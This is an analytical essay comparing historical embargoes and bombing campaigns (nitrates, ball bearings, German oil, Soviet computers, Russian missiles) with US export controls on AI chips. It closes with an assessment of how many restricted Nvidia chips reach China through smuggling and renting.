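Olson's main example was British food. In 1914 Britain grew 35 per cent of its calories and Germany 80 per cent, so Britain looked far more vulnerable. Germany's navy expected to starve Britain out within six months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month, and in April 1917 submarines sank more than 850,000 tons. According to Broadberry and Vonyó, Britain coped by grouping merchant ships into escorted convoys, buying more from North America to shorten voyages, putting off building work that needed bulky imports,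 and ploughing up pasture to grow grain and potatoes. Average food consumption stayed above the 3,300 calories a day that experts thought a working man needed.

Britain could do this because it was rich and its markets and government could move resources to where they were needed. It also still had the Atlantic trade. Olson thought substitution had limits and worked best for wealthy countries that had lost only part of their supply.

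### Oil, 1944

Germany had very little oil of its own, so it had built plants that turned coal into fuel to replace imports. By 1944, thirteen of these plants made nearly all of its aviation fuel, and three newer ones made the rest. Supplies had been tight throughout the war, so Germany had already cut most of the uses it could do without.

Allied bombers began attacking the plants in May 1944. The fall in output over the next few months was far steeper than anything at Schweinfurt:

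| Monthly output of the synthetic plants | All products | Aviation fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 316,000 tons | 175,000 tons |
| June 1944 | 107,000 tons | not given |
| July 1944 | not given | 30,000 tons |
| September 1944 | 17,000 tons | 5,000 tons |

Germany responded as energetically as before, giving another official overriding priority and putting as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs, new plants and underground sites. But a synthetic oil plant was a huge connected system that engineers could not easily split up, and the Allies kept bombing. At Leuna, by then the largest of the oil plants, workers restored partial production about ten days after the first attack on 12 May. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to 75 per cent of capacity, but more raids followed within days. Over the year the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, with 6,552 bomber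 flights and 18,328 tons of bombs, and held it to an average of 9 per cent of capacity.

Germany's fuel stocks masked some of the damage for about six months, but then they were nearly gone. The air force cut pilot training, and panzer units ran out of fuel in the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, which depended on capturing Allied supplies. In early 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol to move.

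The same plants also made much of Germany's nitrogen, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000. Germany first took nitrogen from its farms, as it had in the First World War, but by the end of 1944 little was left to take, and munitions makers were filling shells partly with rock salt. Leuna had helped Germany escape the nitrate blockade of 1914, but concentrating so much production in a few large plants also gave Germany's enemies a new target.

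Historians disagree about how much oil contributed to the final collapse. Soviet troops occupied Romania, another major source, in August 1944. According to Harrison, the American investigators wished the Allies had bombed the oil plants sooner and more often, but their British counterparts thought attacks on the railways did more to end fuel supplies. The heavy rail attacks of September and October cannot explain the first fall in production, which came earlier. Cutting off Germany's oil worked, but it took air superiority, constantly repeated bombing and an advancing army.

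### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on communist countries through a committee called CoCom. It restricted advanced computers and chipmaking equipment. Western governments mostly hoped to preserve a lead, since they knew the Soviet Union could build its own computers.

Soviet engineers had designed some good computers. The BESM-6, which entered service in the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second, perhaps a third of the speed of the best American machine of 1964. But the Soviet government wanted many more computers, with software to run on them, so it decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The new machines could run IBM's programs. The first models appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet bloc factories went on to copy American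 minicomputers and microprocessors.

Soviet buyers also used front companies. In 1983, officials in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union, but other machines got through.

None of this closed the gap. The American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak speed of about 160 million operations a second, and the Soviet Elbrus-2 came close to that only in the mid-1980s, with ten processors. By 1988 Cray was selling a machine with a peak above 2 billion. The Soviet lag had grown from roughly four or five years in the late 1960s to nearly ten.

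Copying was part of the reason for the lag. An engineer who starts copying a machine after it goes on sale and takes seven years to finish will be at least seven years behind. Chips also became harder to copy as they improved, because making them required the right machines and materials as well as the design. Smuggling in a computer did not give the buyer the ability to make another.

It is much harder to say how much of the lag the controls caused. Soviet factories had poor quality control and little reason to please their customers, and central planners were slow to adopt new products. Several West European computer makers also lost ground to IBM, though they faced no embargo. The controls probably weakened an industry that was already weak. CoCom closed in 1994, after the bloc it was meant to restrain had collapsed, so nobody can say whether the lag would have kept growing.

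### Intel chips and the Sunway TaihuLight, 2015–16

In February 2015 the United States put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List because it suspected them of working on nuclear weapons. They were the National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. Washington then refused Intel a licence to supply Xeon chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer, which the university had built with Intel processors.

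In June 2016 China announced a faster one, the Sunway TaihuLight. It reached 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion operations a second) on LINPACK, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. SC16 (2016), the website of an American supercomputing conference, described it as nearly three times as fast and three times as efficient as the machine it displaced. CIO's *China builds world’s fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* highlighted its ShenWei processors, which came from a laboratory in Wuxi. Many people took this as proof that the American refusal had backfired almost at once.

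The dates do not support such a simple account, because designing a new processor and building a supercomputer around it usually takes several years, and only about 16 months passed between the listing and the announcement. Slides by the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra (2016) show that China already had an earlier Sunway machine, BlueLight, with a 16-core processor. BlueLight dated from 2011. TaihuLight's designers must have begun work on its 260-core processor well before 2015. TaihuLight was also in Wuxi, whose centre was not one of the four that the United States had listed.

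The refusal did affect its target, Tianhe-2. Dongarra's slides dated the machine's upgrade, which was to use Chinese chips instead of Intel's, to 2017. They also describe a wider change after the American decision, with three separate Chinese projects, a new emphasis on Chinese hardware and software, and a plan for a much larger system with no American chips. So the refusal probably had more influence on what China built after TaihuLight than on TaihuLight itself.

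TaihuLight also had a serious weakness in how slowly it read from memory. According to Rupp (2016), each of its processor's four groups of cores can do 765 billion operations a second but read only 34 billion bytes a second from memory. A number in scientific computing normally takes up eight bytes, so the processor has to do about 180 operations on each number it fetches to stay fully busy. LINPACK suits this design because it reuses its data heavily. Many scientific programs don't, and on a benchmark that stresses memory, TaihuLight was slower than the Tianhe-2, which it had replaced at the top of the list. A target of restrictions can therefore choose a measure, such as LINPACK performance, on which to catch up.

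### Famous failures

People remember failed embargoes better than successful ones. Haber-Bosch earned its inventors Nobel prizes and now helps to feed the world, and TaihuLight topped a public ranking. When a restriction succeeds, the result is often a weapon that nobody built or a company that never grew, and no one writes its history. Any list of well-known cases, including the five here, will therefore make substitution look easier than it is, and the share that failed should not be treated as the probability that an embargo will fail.

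The evidence is also narrow. Harrison thinks at least 80 per cent of what researchers know about the history of economic warfare comes from the case of Germany between 1914 and 1945. Germany had the world's leading chemical industry, so its success with nitrogen is a poor guide to what an average country could do.

Even the German records contain successful attacks that far fewer people have heard of than the raids on Schweinfurt. The Survey reports that one raid in August 1944 knocked out the Opel lorry factory at Brandenburg, which did not recover. By December, lorry production had fallen to about 35 per cent of its level in the first half of the year.

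Planners can also overestimate substitution. The Allies never prioritized bombing German power stations, partly because they believed the grid could make up for any losses by moving electricity between regions. After the war the Survey found that this was wrong. German officials had known the system was fragile and had worried that the Allies would find out. Losing 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

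### When denial works, and what AI chips have in common with each case

The table sets out the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Substitute available at the start | Less valuable uses to cut | Completeness of denial | Did the target have to match a moving frontier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | Yes, on a small scale | Fertiliser | Nearly total for Chilean supplies | No | Explosives continued, but farming suffered |
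| Ball bearings | Plain bearings and stocks | Many | At most half of capacity, briefly | No | No measurable effect on arms production |
| Oil | Very little | Few, after years of shortage | About 95 per cent of synthetic output | No | Aircraft and tanks ran out of fuel |
| Soviet computers | Older designs and copies | Few, because computers were scarce | Leaky, but lasting 45 years | Yes | The lag grew |
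| Supercomputer chips | A Chinese processor in development | Not tested | Limited to particular buyers | Yes | A record machine, and a delayed upgrade |

The time a target had to adapt mattered in every case. In the First World War, Germany had nine months between the start of the war and BASF's first concentrated nitric acid, with stocks and other sources to cover the gap. In the Second, it had four months without another raid after the second attack on Schweinfurt, but during the oil campaign it had only days or weeks between attacks on Leuna. Export controls on AI chips have so far been closer to Schweinfurt, because about a year passed between the first rule and the one that closed its main loophole, and Chinese companies used such gaps to stockpile. A government that wants the effect of the oil campaign has to keep closing new routes as buyers find them.

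Huawei already had working AI chips in 2022, as BASF had a working ammonia plant in 1914, so China's task, like Germany's, was mainly to increase production. BASF could build more plants with German steel and engineers, but Huawei needs chipmaking machines that China cannot yet fully replace, and the United States and its allies restrict those as well. By contrast, when Washington withheld finished processors from a few buyers in 2015, Chinese chip designers could still use most foreign tools and factories.

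Like ball bearings, AI chips have many uses that are not vital. If chips are scarce, a government or company can move them from advertising or video recommendation to a leading laboratory. Heim makes Olson's argument about AI when he points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. This implies that a shortage will limit how widely China can use AI before it affects China's best models.

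With compute, the most valuable use keeps growing. A German tank needed about the same bearings in 1944 as in 1943, but by McGuire's figure, the compute used in frontier training runs grows 4.2 times a year. In the metal example, an embargo that removed half the supply left 50 tons, easily enough for the 20 tons that went into weapons. If weapons needed 4.2 times as much metal the next year, they would take 84 tons, more than the country had even if it stopped every other use. Any shortage of compute would develop more slowly than this, because a country's supply of chips also grows and better methods can reduce the compute a given model needs. But even a large surplus can disappear within a few years.

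Of the five cases, Soviet computing is the closest to AI chips in how quickly the product went out of date. Nitric acid from Oppau was as good as acid made from Chilean nitrate and would still be as good ten years later, but a copied computer was out of date when it left the factory. Similarly, a Chinese chip that matches an H100 in 2027 will compete with whatever Nvidia is selling by then. The oil campaign is a weaker comparison, partly because chips keep working for years while fuel can be used only once, but mostly because the chip controls have come nowhere near removing 95 per cent of China's supply.

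The Soviet comparison can also mislead, because Soviet computer factories sold to ministries that had to take what the planners gave them, whereas Huawei and its Chinese competitors have to win customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which will complain about bad chips and buy more of the good ones. China is also the world's largest manufacturer and trades with nearly everyone, so it has many more sources of parts, engineers and ideas than the Soviet Union had.

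## Russia's missile production since 2022

Russia ran low on precision missiles but then raised production of its main types severalfold. In 2022, Western and Ukrainian officials had said repeatedly that it was running out, and some thought export controls on chips would keep it from making many more. Before the increase, Russia seems to have fired far fewer ballistic missiles in 2023 than in 2022. In December 2022 the Ukrainian general Vadym Skibitskyi estimated that Russia had enough missiles for three to five more large attacks. In August 2026 he said its factories were beating their monthly targets.

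### The forecasts of 2022

Saradzhyan (2022) collected most of the claims below in *Russia Is Running Out of Missiles ... or Not*. The Pentagon official's remark comes from Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022).

| Date in 2022 | Speaker | Claim | Missiles named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A senior Pentagon official | Russia is running low | Cruise missiles, especially air-launched ones |
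| 24 March | Colin Kahl, US under secretary of defense | It is running out | Precision-guided munitions in general |
| 29 April | Unnamed Western officials | It is running short | Kalibr cruise missiles |
| 5 May | Sir Tony Radakin, head of the British armed forces | It is running out | None |
| 27 August | Ukrainian military intelligence | 80 per cent of the pre-war stock is gone | Iskander ballistic missiles |
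| 22 November | Ukrainian defence ministry | 119 remain, from 900 before the war and 48 made since | Iskander |
| 23 November | Lloyd Austin, US defense secretary | Stocks are much smaller, and chip restrictions will prevent rapid replacement | Precision-guided munitions in general |
| 12 December | Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence | Enough remain for three to five waves of 80 to 90 missiles | None |

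Most of the forecasters Saradzhyan found did not say which missiles Russia would run out of, or when, so their claims are hard to test. Austin's claim is easier to test because it predicts slow production. Shagina and Kilcrease (2022), in *Can Russia Rebuild Its Tech Sector with China’s Help?*, made the stronger claim that without advanced imported chips Russia "can't restock precision munitions". In April 2023, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Military Industry Forecast 2023-2025* (2023) still predicted that, with few exceptions, Russia's arms industry could not significantly increase its capacity.

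Russia's missile stocks were probably low. *Out of Stock?*, a CSIS report by Bergmann and colleagues (2023), describes two Kh-101 cruise missiles that Russia fired in November 2022, no more than two months after making them. A country with plenty of older missiles would have less reason to do that. But outsiders' estimates of how low the stocks were varied widely. The Ukrainian ministry's figures implied that Russia had used 87 per cent of its Iskanders. On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported an estimate of 50 per cent from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, which had also relied on Ukrainian officials.

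Skibitskyi estimated that Russia had between 240 and 450 missiles in stock. His estimate left out new production, which James O'Brien of the US State Department put at 60 to 90 missiles and other strategic weapons a month. That would be enough for roughly one more wave each month, so the attacks would have slowed but continued after the stock ran out.

### Production and launches up to 2026

| Estimated output per month | Start of the war | Early 2023 | 2025 | July 2026 |
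|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | 5 (2021) | 30 | 50 | 87 |
| Kalibr cruise missile | not given | 20 | 30 to 50 | 29 |
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | 5 (February to November 2022) | not given | 40 to 50 | 65 |

The 2021 figure of 56 for the Kh-101 comes from *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026). Most of the other figures are Ukrainian official estimates reported by Saradzhyan, Bergmann and colleagues, Defence Industry Europe (*How many cruise and ballistic missiles can Russia's defence industry produce?*) and Shumlianskyi (*How many more missiles does Russia have*, 2026).

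If these estimates are even roughly right, Austin was wrong. Within a few months of his statement, Russia was making Kh-101s about six times as fast as in 2021. The comparison somewhat overstates Russia's achievement, because orders in 2021 were at peacetime levels, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia aims to produce 633 Kh-101 missiles in 2025, investigation finds* (2025) reports that factories later worked three shifts. Kalibr output has grown much less.

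Ukrainian estimates of Russian missile production have probably been too high at some times and too low at others. Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?* compares a July 2024 estimate of 720 to 840 Iskanders a year with procurement documents, which show orders for 598 in 2024 and 643 in 2025. Russia fired only about 200 to 250 in 2024 and 350 to 400 in 2025, and probably did not store enough to explain the difference. Ukraine may want to exaggerate Russian production so that its allies send interceptors sooner.

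Launches are easier to count than factory output, but counts of launches also differ. For ballistic missiles in 2025, Missile Matters gives 425 to 500 at most. A *New York Times* count, reproduced in Adamfoxie's *Russia Rich in Ballistic Missiles Ukraine is Short in Ways to Neutralized* (2026), is nearly 600. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives an average of about 60 a month, or 720 a year. Some of the disagreement is about which missiles to include. For July 2026, Skibitskyi's figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track* add up to 351 missiles of all kinds. Shumlianskyi's total is 474, but it includes 124 missiles of types that Skibitskyi leaves out, which is almost exactly the difference.

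The *New York Times* count for 2023 is only 74, but that was an unusually quiet year. Many accounts start there and so describe an enormous increase. *Putin escalates ballistic missile attacks as Patriot shortages leave Ukraine defenseless* (Kuskevics, 2026) projects nearly fifteen times as many for 2026. By the Ukrainian ministry's figures, however, Russia had already fired about 830 Iskanders in the first nine months of the war. Even if the true number was half that, Russia cut its use of ballistic missiles very sharply once the stock was low, and took about two years to raise it again. The forecasters were right about that shortage but wrong to think Russia could not recover from it.

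Total missile use has not returned to its first-year level either. Russia used about 5,000 missiles in the first year of the war, according to Bergmann and colleagues, and 2,400 in 2025, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). The two totals may not cover the same types of missile, and the first includes many that Russia had stockpiled before the war.

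Russia has kept firing Iskander missiles without building up a large stock of them. In November 2022, Ukraine estimated that Russia had 119 left. In October 2026, NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* gave a Ukrainian estimate of about 115. Russia had nearly run out at that level in 2022, when it was making about five a month, but in 2026 it was making up to 65 a month. The 2026 estimate put stocks of some other types much higher, at more than 450 Kalibrs and more than 600 Onyx anti-ship missiles, which Russia also fires at targets on land. Shumlianskyi concludes that Russia is unlikely to run out, though attacking much more often would require pauses or less accurate missiles. Russia has already suspended production of the Kinzhal and the Kh-32 to free fuel, parts and money for other missiles.

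### How Russia got the parts

*Crafting the Russian War Economy*, an October 2024 report by Gorenburg, Bendett and colleagues from the American research organisation CNA, describes how Russia made its own versions of Western products, bought Western products through countries that had not joined the sanctions, and turned to friendly governments for weapons and technology.

A stockpile gave Russia time to do this. In *Will Russia ever run out of tanks, planes, missiles and kamikaze drones?*, a summary of the CNA report, Gusiev writes that Russia had bought up foreign chips before the invasion because it expected sanctions. Shagina and Kilcrease, by contrast, had inferred from early stoppages in Russian factories that industry had seen no need to hoard.

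New supply routes then replaced the old ones. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) reports that Russian imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 but later returned to pre-war levels. According to one analysis it cites, more than three quarters of sales to Russia in late 2022 went through a middleman in China, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. The United Arab Emirates exported fifteen times as many chips to Russia in 2022 as in 2021. Trade records in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) show that KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying in Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China.

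Hayes reports that the wreckage of Russian missiles contains many ordinary commercial parts, but that nobody has found direct evidence that Russian forces took them from household appliances. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had told the Senate in May 2022 that they were taking parts from dishwashers and refrigerators, and many people repeated this as a sign of desperation. Russia had little reason to take appliances apart when distributors sold the same kinds of chips new. Feldstein and Brauer explain that when engineers could not get military-grade chips that withstand heat, they used ordinary ones and added heat sinks and thick insulation.

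Russian factories also replaced some foreign parts with Russian ones. Investigators examined a Kh-69 cruise missile made in the spring of 2024 and sorted its components by year of manufacture. Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the parts from 2021, but 90 per cent of those from 2023. This probably overstates the change, because foreign parts now take longer to reach the factory, so the newest parts in a missile tend to be Russian. Still, almost half of all the parts that could be dated were Russian, a large share for a country whose chip industry Western officials had dismissed.

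For some attacks, Russia replaced missiles with drones. Iran supplied the Shahed-136, a slow attack drone that costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, and helped Russia build its own. Russian drone attacks rose from 3,010 in 2022 to 26,327 in 2025, according to NV's *Drone terror by numbers*. By October 2026 Russia was making about 10,000 drones a month, including unarmed decoys. These drones need imported electronics even more than missiles do. Investigators traced more than 1,400 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones to a brand, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign. Export controls had the least effect on the cheapest and most common parts, and Russia moved towards a weapon made almost entirely of them.

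Besides drones from its allies, Russia received ballistic missiles from North Korea. Khomenko reports in *China’s Exports Help Russia Triple Production of Iskander Missiles* that CSIS largely attributes the rise in Iskander output to Chinese goods, including a chemical for rocket fuel. Chip restrictions alone would not have prevented that trade.

### What the controls achieved

Export controls made Russia's chip supplies more expensive, slower and less reliable. Bergmann and colleagues cite an estimate that Russia spent $2.45 billion on imported semiconductors in 2022, up from $1.82 billion the year before. Feldstein and Brauer found that fewer transistors and microprocessors arrived during part of that period, so Russia was probably paying more for each chip, although the two findings may cover different goods. A US Treasury official said that nearly 40 per cent of the simpler chips Russia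 received from China were defective. Replacing a Western chip with a Chinese one can also require redesigning the equipment around it, which may take years.

Gorenburg and colleagues judge that the controls constrained missile production without stopping it. According to Gusiev's account of their report, the shortage of modern machine tools did more harm than the shortage of chips, and both the number and the quality of missiles seemed to be falling. The evidence for a fall was indirect and is hard to reconcile with Russia's missile launches in 2025 and 2026. The weaker claim that Russia would have made more missiles without the controls is much more plausible. Russia probably made fewer Iskanders in 2024 and 2025 than the government had ordered, but labour shortages and Ukrainian attacks on factories may also have limited production, so the whole shortfall cannot be attributed to the controls.

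The quality of Russia's missiles is harder to judge. Bergmann and colleagues expected Russia's advanced equipment to get worse, at least temporarily. NV reports that some Kh-101s have failed to separate cleanly from the bomber and that whole batches have gone back to the factory. Hurried production could cause these problems as easily as bad parts. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans nevertheless find that Russia has improved its precision-strike forces in quantity and quality since 2022. Much of that improvement came from better planning and using cheap drones alongside missiles, which chip controls could not prevent.

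### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Leading AI chips are harder to obtain secretly than missile parts. The Kh-69 contained almost 800 intact components, so a missile factory may need tens of thousands of parts a month, but many of them are simple parts such as voltage converters. One European manufacturer told investigators that it could not control where its parts went because they have many civilian uses, carry no serial numbers, and pass through several distributors and online shops. Only a few companies design leading AI chips, and a frontier developer needs a very large number of these chips. Epoch AI assumed a price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost $4 billion, considerably more than the value of all Russia's semiconductor imports in 2022.

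Russia could also buy from neighbouring China, which had an electronics industry big enough to supply it and a government that would not join the sanctions. China has no such neighbour for advanced AI chips, and some of the countries it could buy through are more exposed to American pressure. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, needed American technology and had to choose between the US and China. Feldstein and Brauer describe how US officials persuaded it to cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, even while traders in the same country were selling chips to Russia.

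In other ways, China is better placed than Russia to withstand chip restrictions. It makes its own AI chips, whereas Russian chip factories are about fifteen years behind those in the United States, according to Feldstein and Brauer. Chinese developers can also rent chips that stay abroad, while Russia needs physical chips to build into its missiles.

China is much less likely to run out of AI chips than Russia is to run out of missiles, because a missile can be used only once. Russia fired 119 Kh-101s in July 2026 and had no more than 100 in reserve, so if production had stopped, it would have run short within weeks. If China could get no new AI chips, and its existing chips were evenly spread in age and lasted five years each, four fifths would still be working a year later.

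However, older technology is a greater handicap in AI than in missile production. Gusiev says the sanctions have mainly frozen Russia's arms industry at its current level, so it can make existing weapons but not the next generation. For missiles that has been enough. The Iskander entered service in 2006, and CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) finds that Ukraine was stopping only about a tenth of Russian ballistic missiles in 2026, because it was short of interceptors. Russia could also make up for a shortage of good missiles with large numbers of cheap drones, since each drone flies on its own. An AI developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them too, but the chips in a training run have to work as a single system. A Chinese AI industry frozen at one generation of chips could keep running its models for years, but it would need better methods and ever more chips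 to keep up with the frontier.

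## How many restricted chips still reach Chinese users

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought Nvidia chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s into China, and Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of perhaps a million more in data centres abroad. Both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Lawful sales are easier to count. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US began requiring an export licence in April 2025. They seem to have received few of the stronger H200s that the US approved in 2026, mainly because the Chinese government held up the purchases.

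Smuggling, renting and licensed sales need different remedies. Checking where chips are can expose smuggling, but it would not reveal that a Chinese company is renting a chip in Malaysia. More inspectors would not prevent a sale that the Commerce Department has approved.

### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute inside China, but only 3 per cent of the world's. Feith's statement that smuggling may account for a third of China's compute appears to come from this estimate.

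Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips using evidence from both ends of the trade. For the export end, it compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 alleging that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted or missing. It then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

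The paper estimated sales at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

Because nearly all these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a simulation that picks a plausible value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval contains 90 per cent of the results. The export evidence gave a median of 530,000 and the sales evidence 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, with more weight on the export evidence, to get 660,000.

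Averaging the two estimates makes the answer look more precise than it is. The combined interval is narrower than either original, which would make sense if the two methods made unrelated errors, but five of the smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both methods depend heavily on what reporters found. The export evidence alone allows for a total as low as 180,000.

### How much smuggling goes unnoticed

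The assumption that matters most is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central value is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). The export median of 530,000 therefore implies that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives very different totals:

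| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | about 160,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence can't settle which detection rate is right. It chose 25 per cent partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. These comparisons are rather weak, because tax authorities can estimate what they miss by auditing taxpayers at random, but nobody has audited a random sample of exported AI chips.

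Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine tenths of the compute in the allegations. If most smuggling happens in schemes that large, investigators may already have found much of it, because billions of dollars' worth of servers are hard to hide. A 25 per cent detection rate implies that about three more schemes the size of the alleged Supermicro one, or a great many small ones, remain unreported.

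### Three estimates from much the same evidence

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made an earlier estimate for 2024, which ChinaTalk extended to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, and uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
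| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Around a third of these were older A100s, so the total is equivalent to only 103,000 H100s. The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all 140,000 as H100s. Correcting this would lower its two-year total to about 415,000. Epoch AI's figure is higher, mainly because Epoch AI assumes more chips in both years and more of the powerful B200s in 2025.

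The rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro charges became public.

Public records capture very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found only 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university and research purchases. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than 1 per cent of the value American prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone.

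### A check from customs records

In September 2026 Epoch AI looked for smuggling in trade statistics, which do not depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importers have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

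The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices Epoch AI used for the Supermicro servers. If the Chinese figures reflect black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high, the money would buy as few as 90,000. This one route could account for roughly a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

The gap may also have innocent explanations. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so a Malaysian server that reached China through Singapore could appear in only one set of figures. The statistics also do not show which servers contained restricted chips. They are still useful evidence because they are largely independent of the indictments and news reports behind the other estimates, and they suggest smuggling on a similar scale.

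In June 2026, Malaysian officials seized a smaller shipment of 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two associates with conspiracy and smuggling. In its report on China's access to American AI technology, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party values the servers involved at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but they also write that "most of the servers" a middleman company ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

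By Epoch AI's conversion, $2.5 billion is about 141,000 H100-equivalents and $510 million is about 29,000. Prosecutors also still have to prove what an indictment alleges. The one entry in Epoch AI's list that rests on a plea deal is for 1,776 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the compute in the allegations.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less direct. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as missing. They might be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch AI's simulation allows for none of them having gone to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of a much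 larger sum, $12 billion, in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

McGuire thinks Nvidia had reasons to be suspicious early on. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, and four days after a new Singapore company became its owner. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. These facts are a good reason to investigate, but they do not prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

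Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China, but on 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

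Jensen Huang told the committee in his written statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Commerce Department letters may help test this. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator is demanding the letters to see what officials had told the company.

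The testimony did not improve the estimates, because Huang did not say how many chips had been smuggled. McGuire considers this the most important question the hearings left open.

Some smuggled chips may have reached DeepSeek, a leading AI developer. The House committee cites a December 2025 report in The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips. An American official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk doubts how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, since Nvidia will not repair them. If the reports about DeepSeek are right, a capable team can run at least a few thousand chips without Nvidia's repairs.

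### Renting chips instead of importing them

Megaspeed could have given Chinese users access to restricted chips even if it sent none to China. According to McGuire, Alibaba had committed to being its main customer, so a Chinese company may have been using some of the chips that Nvidia did find.

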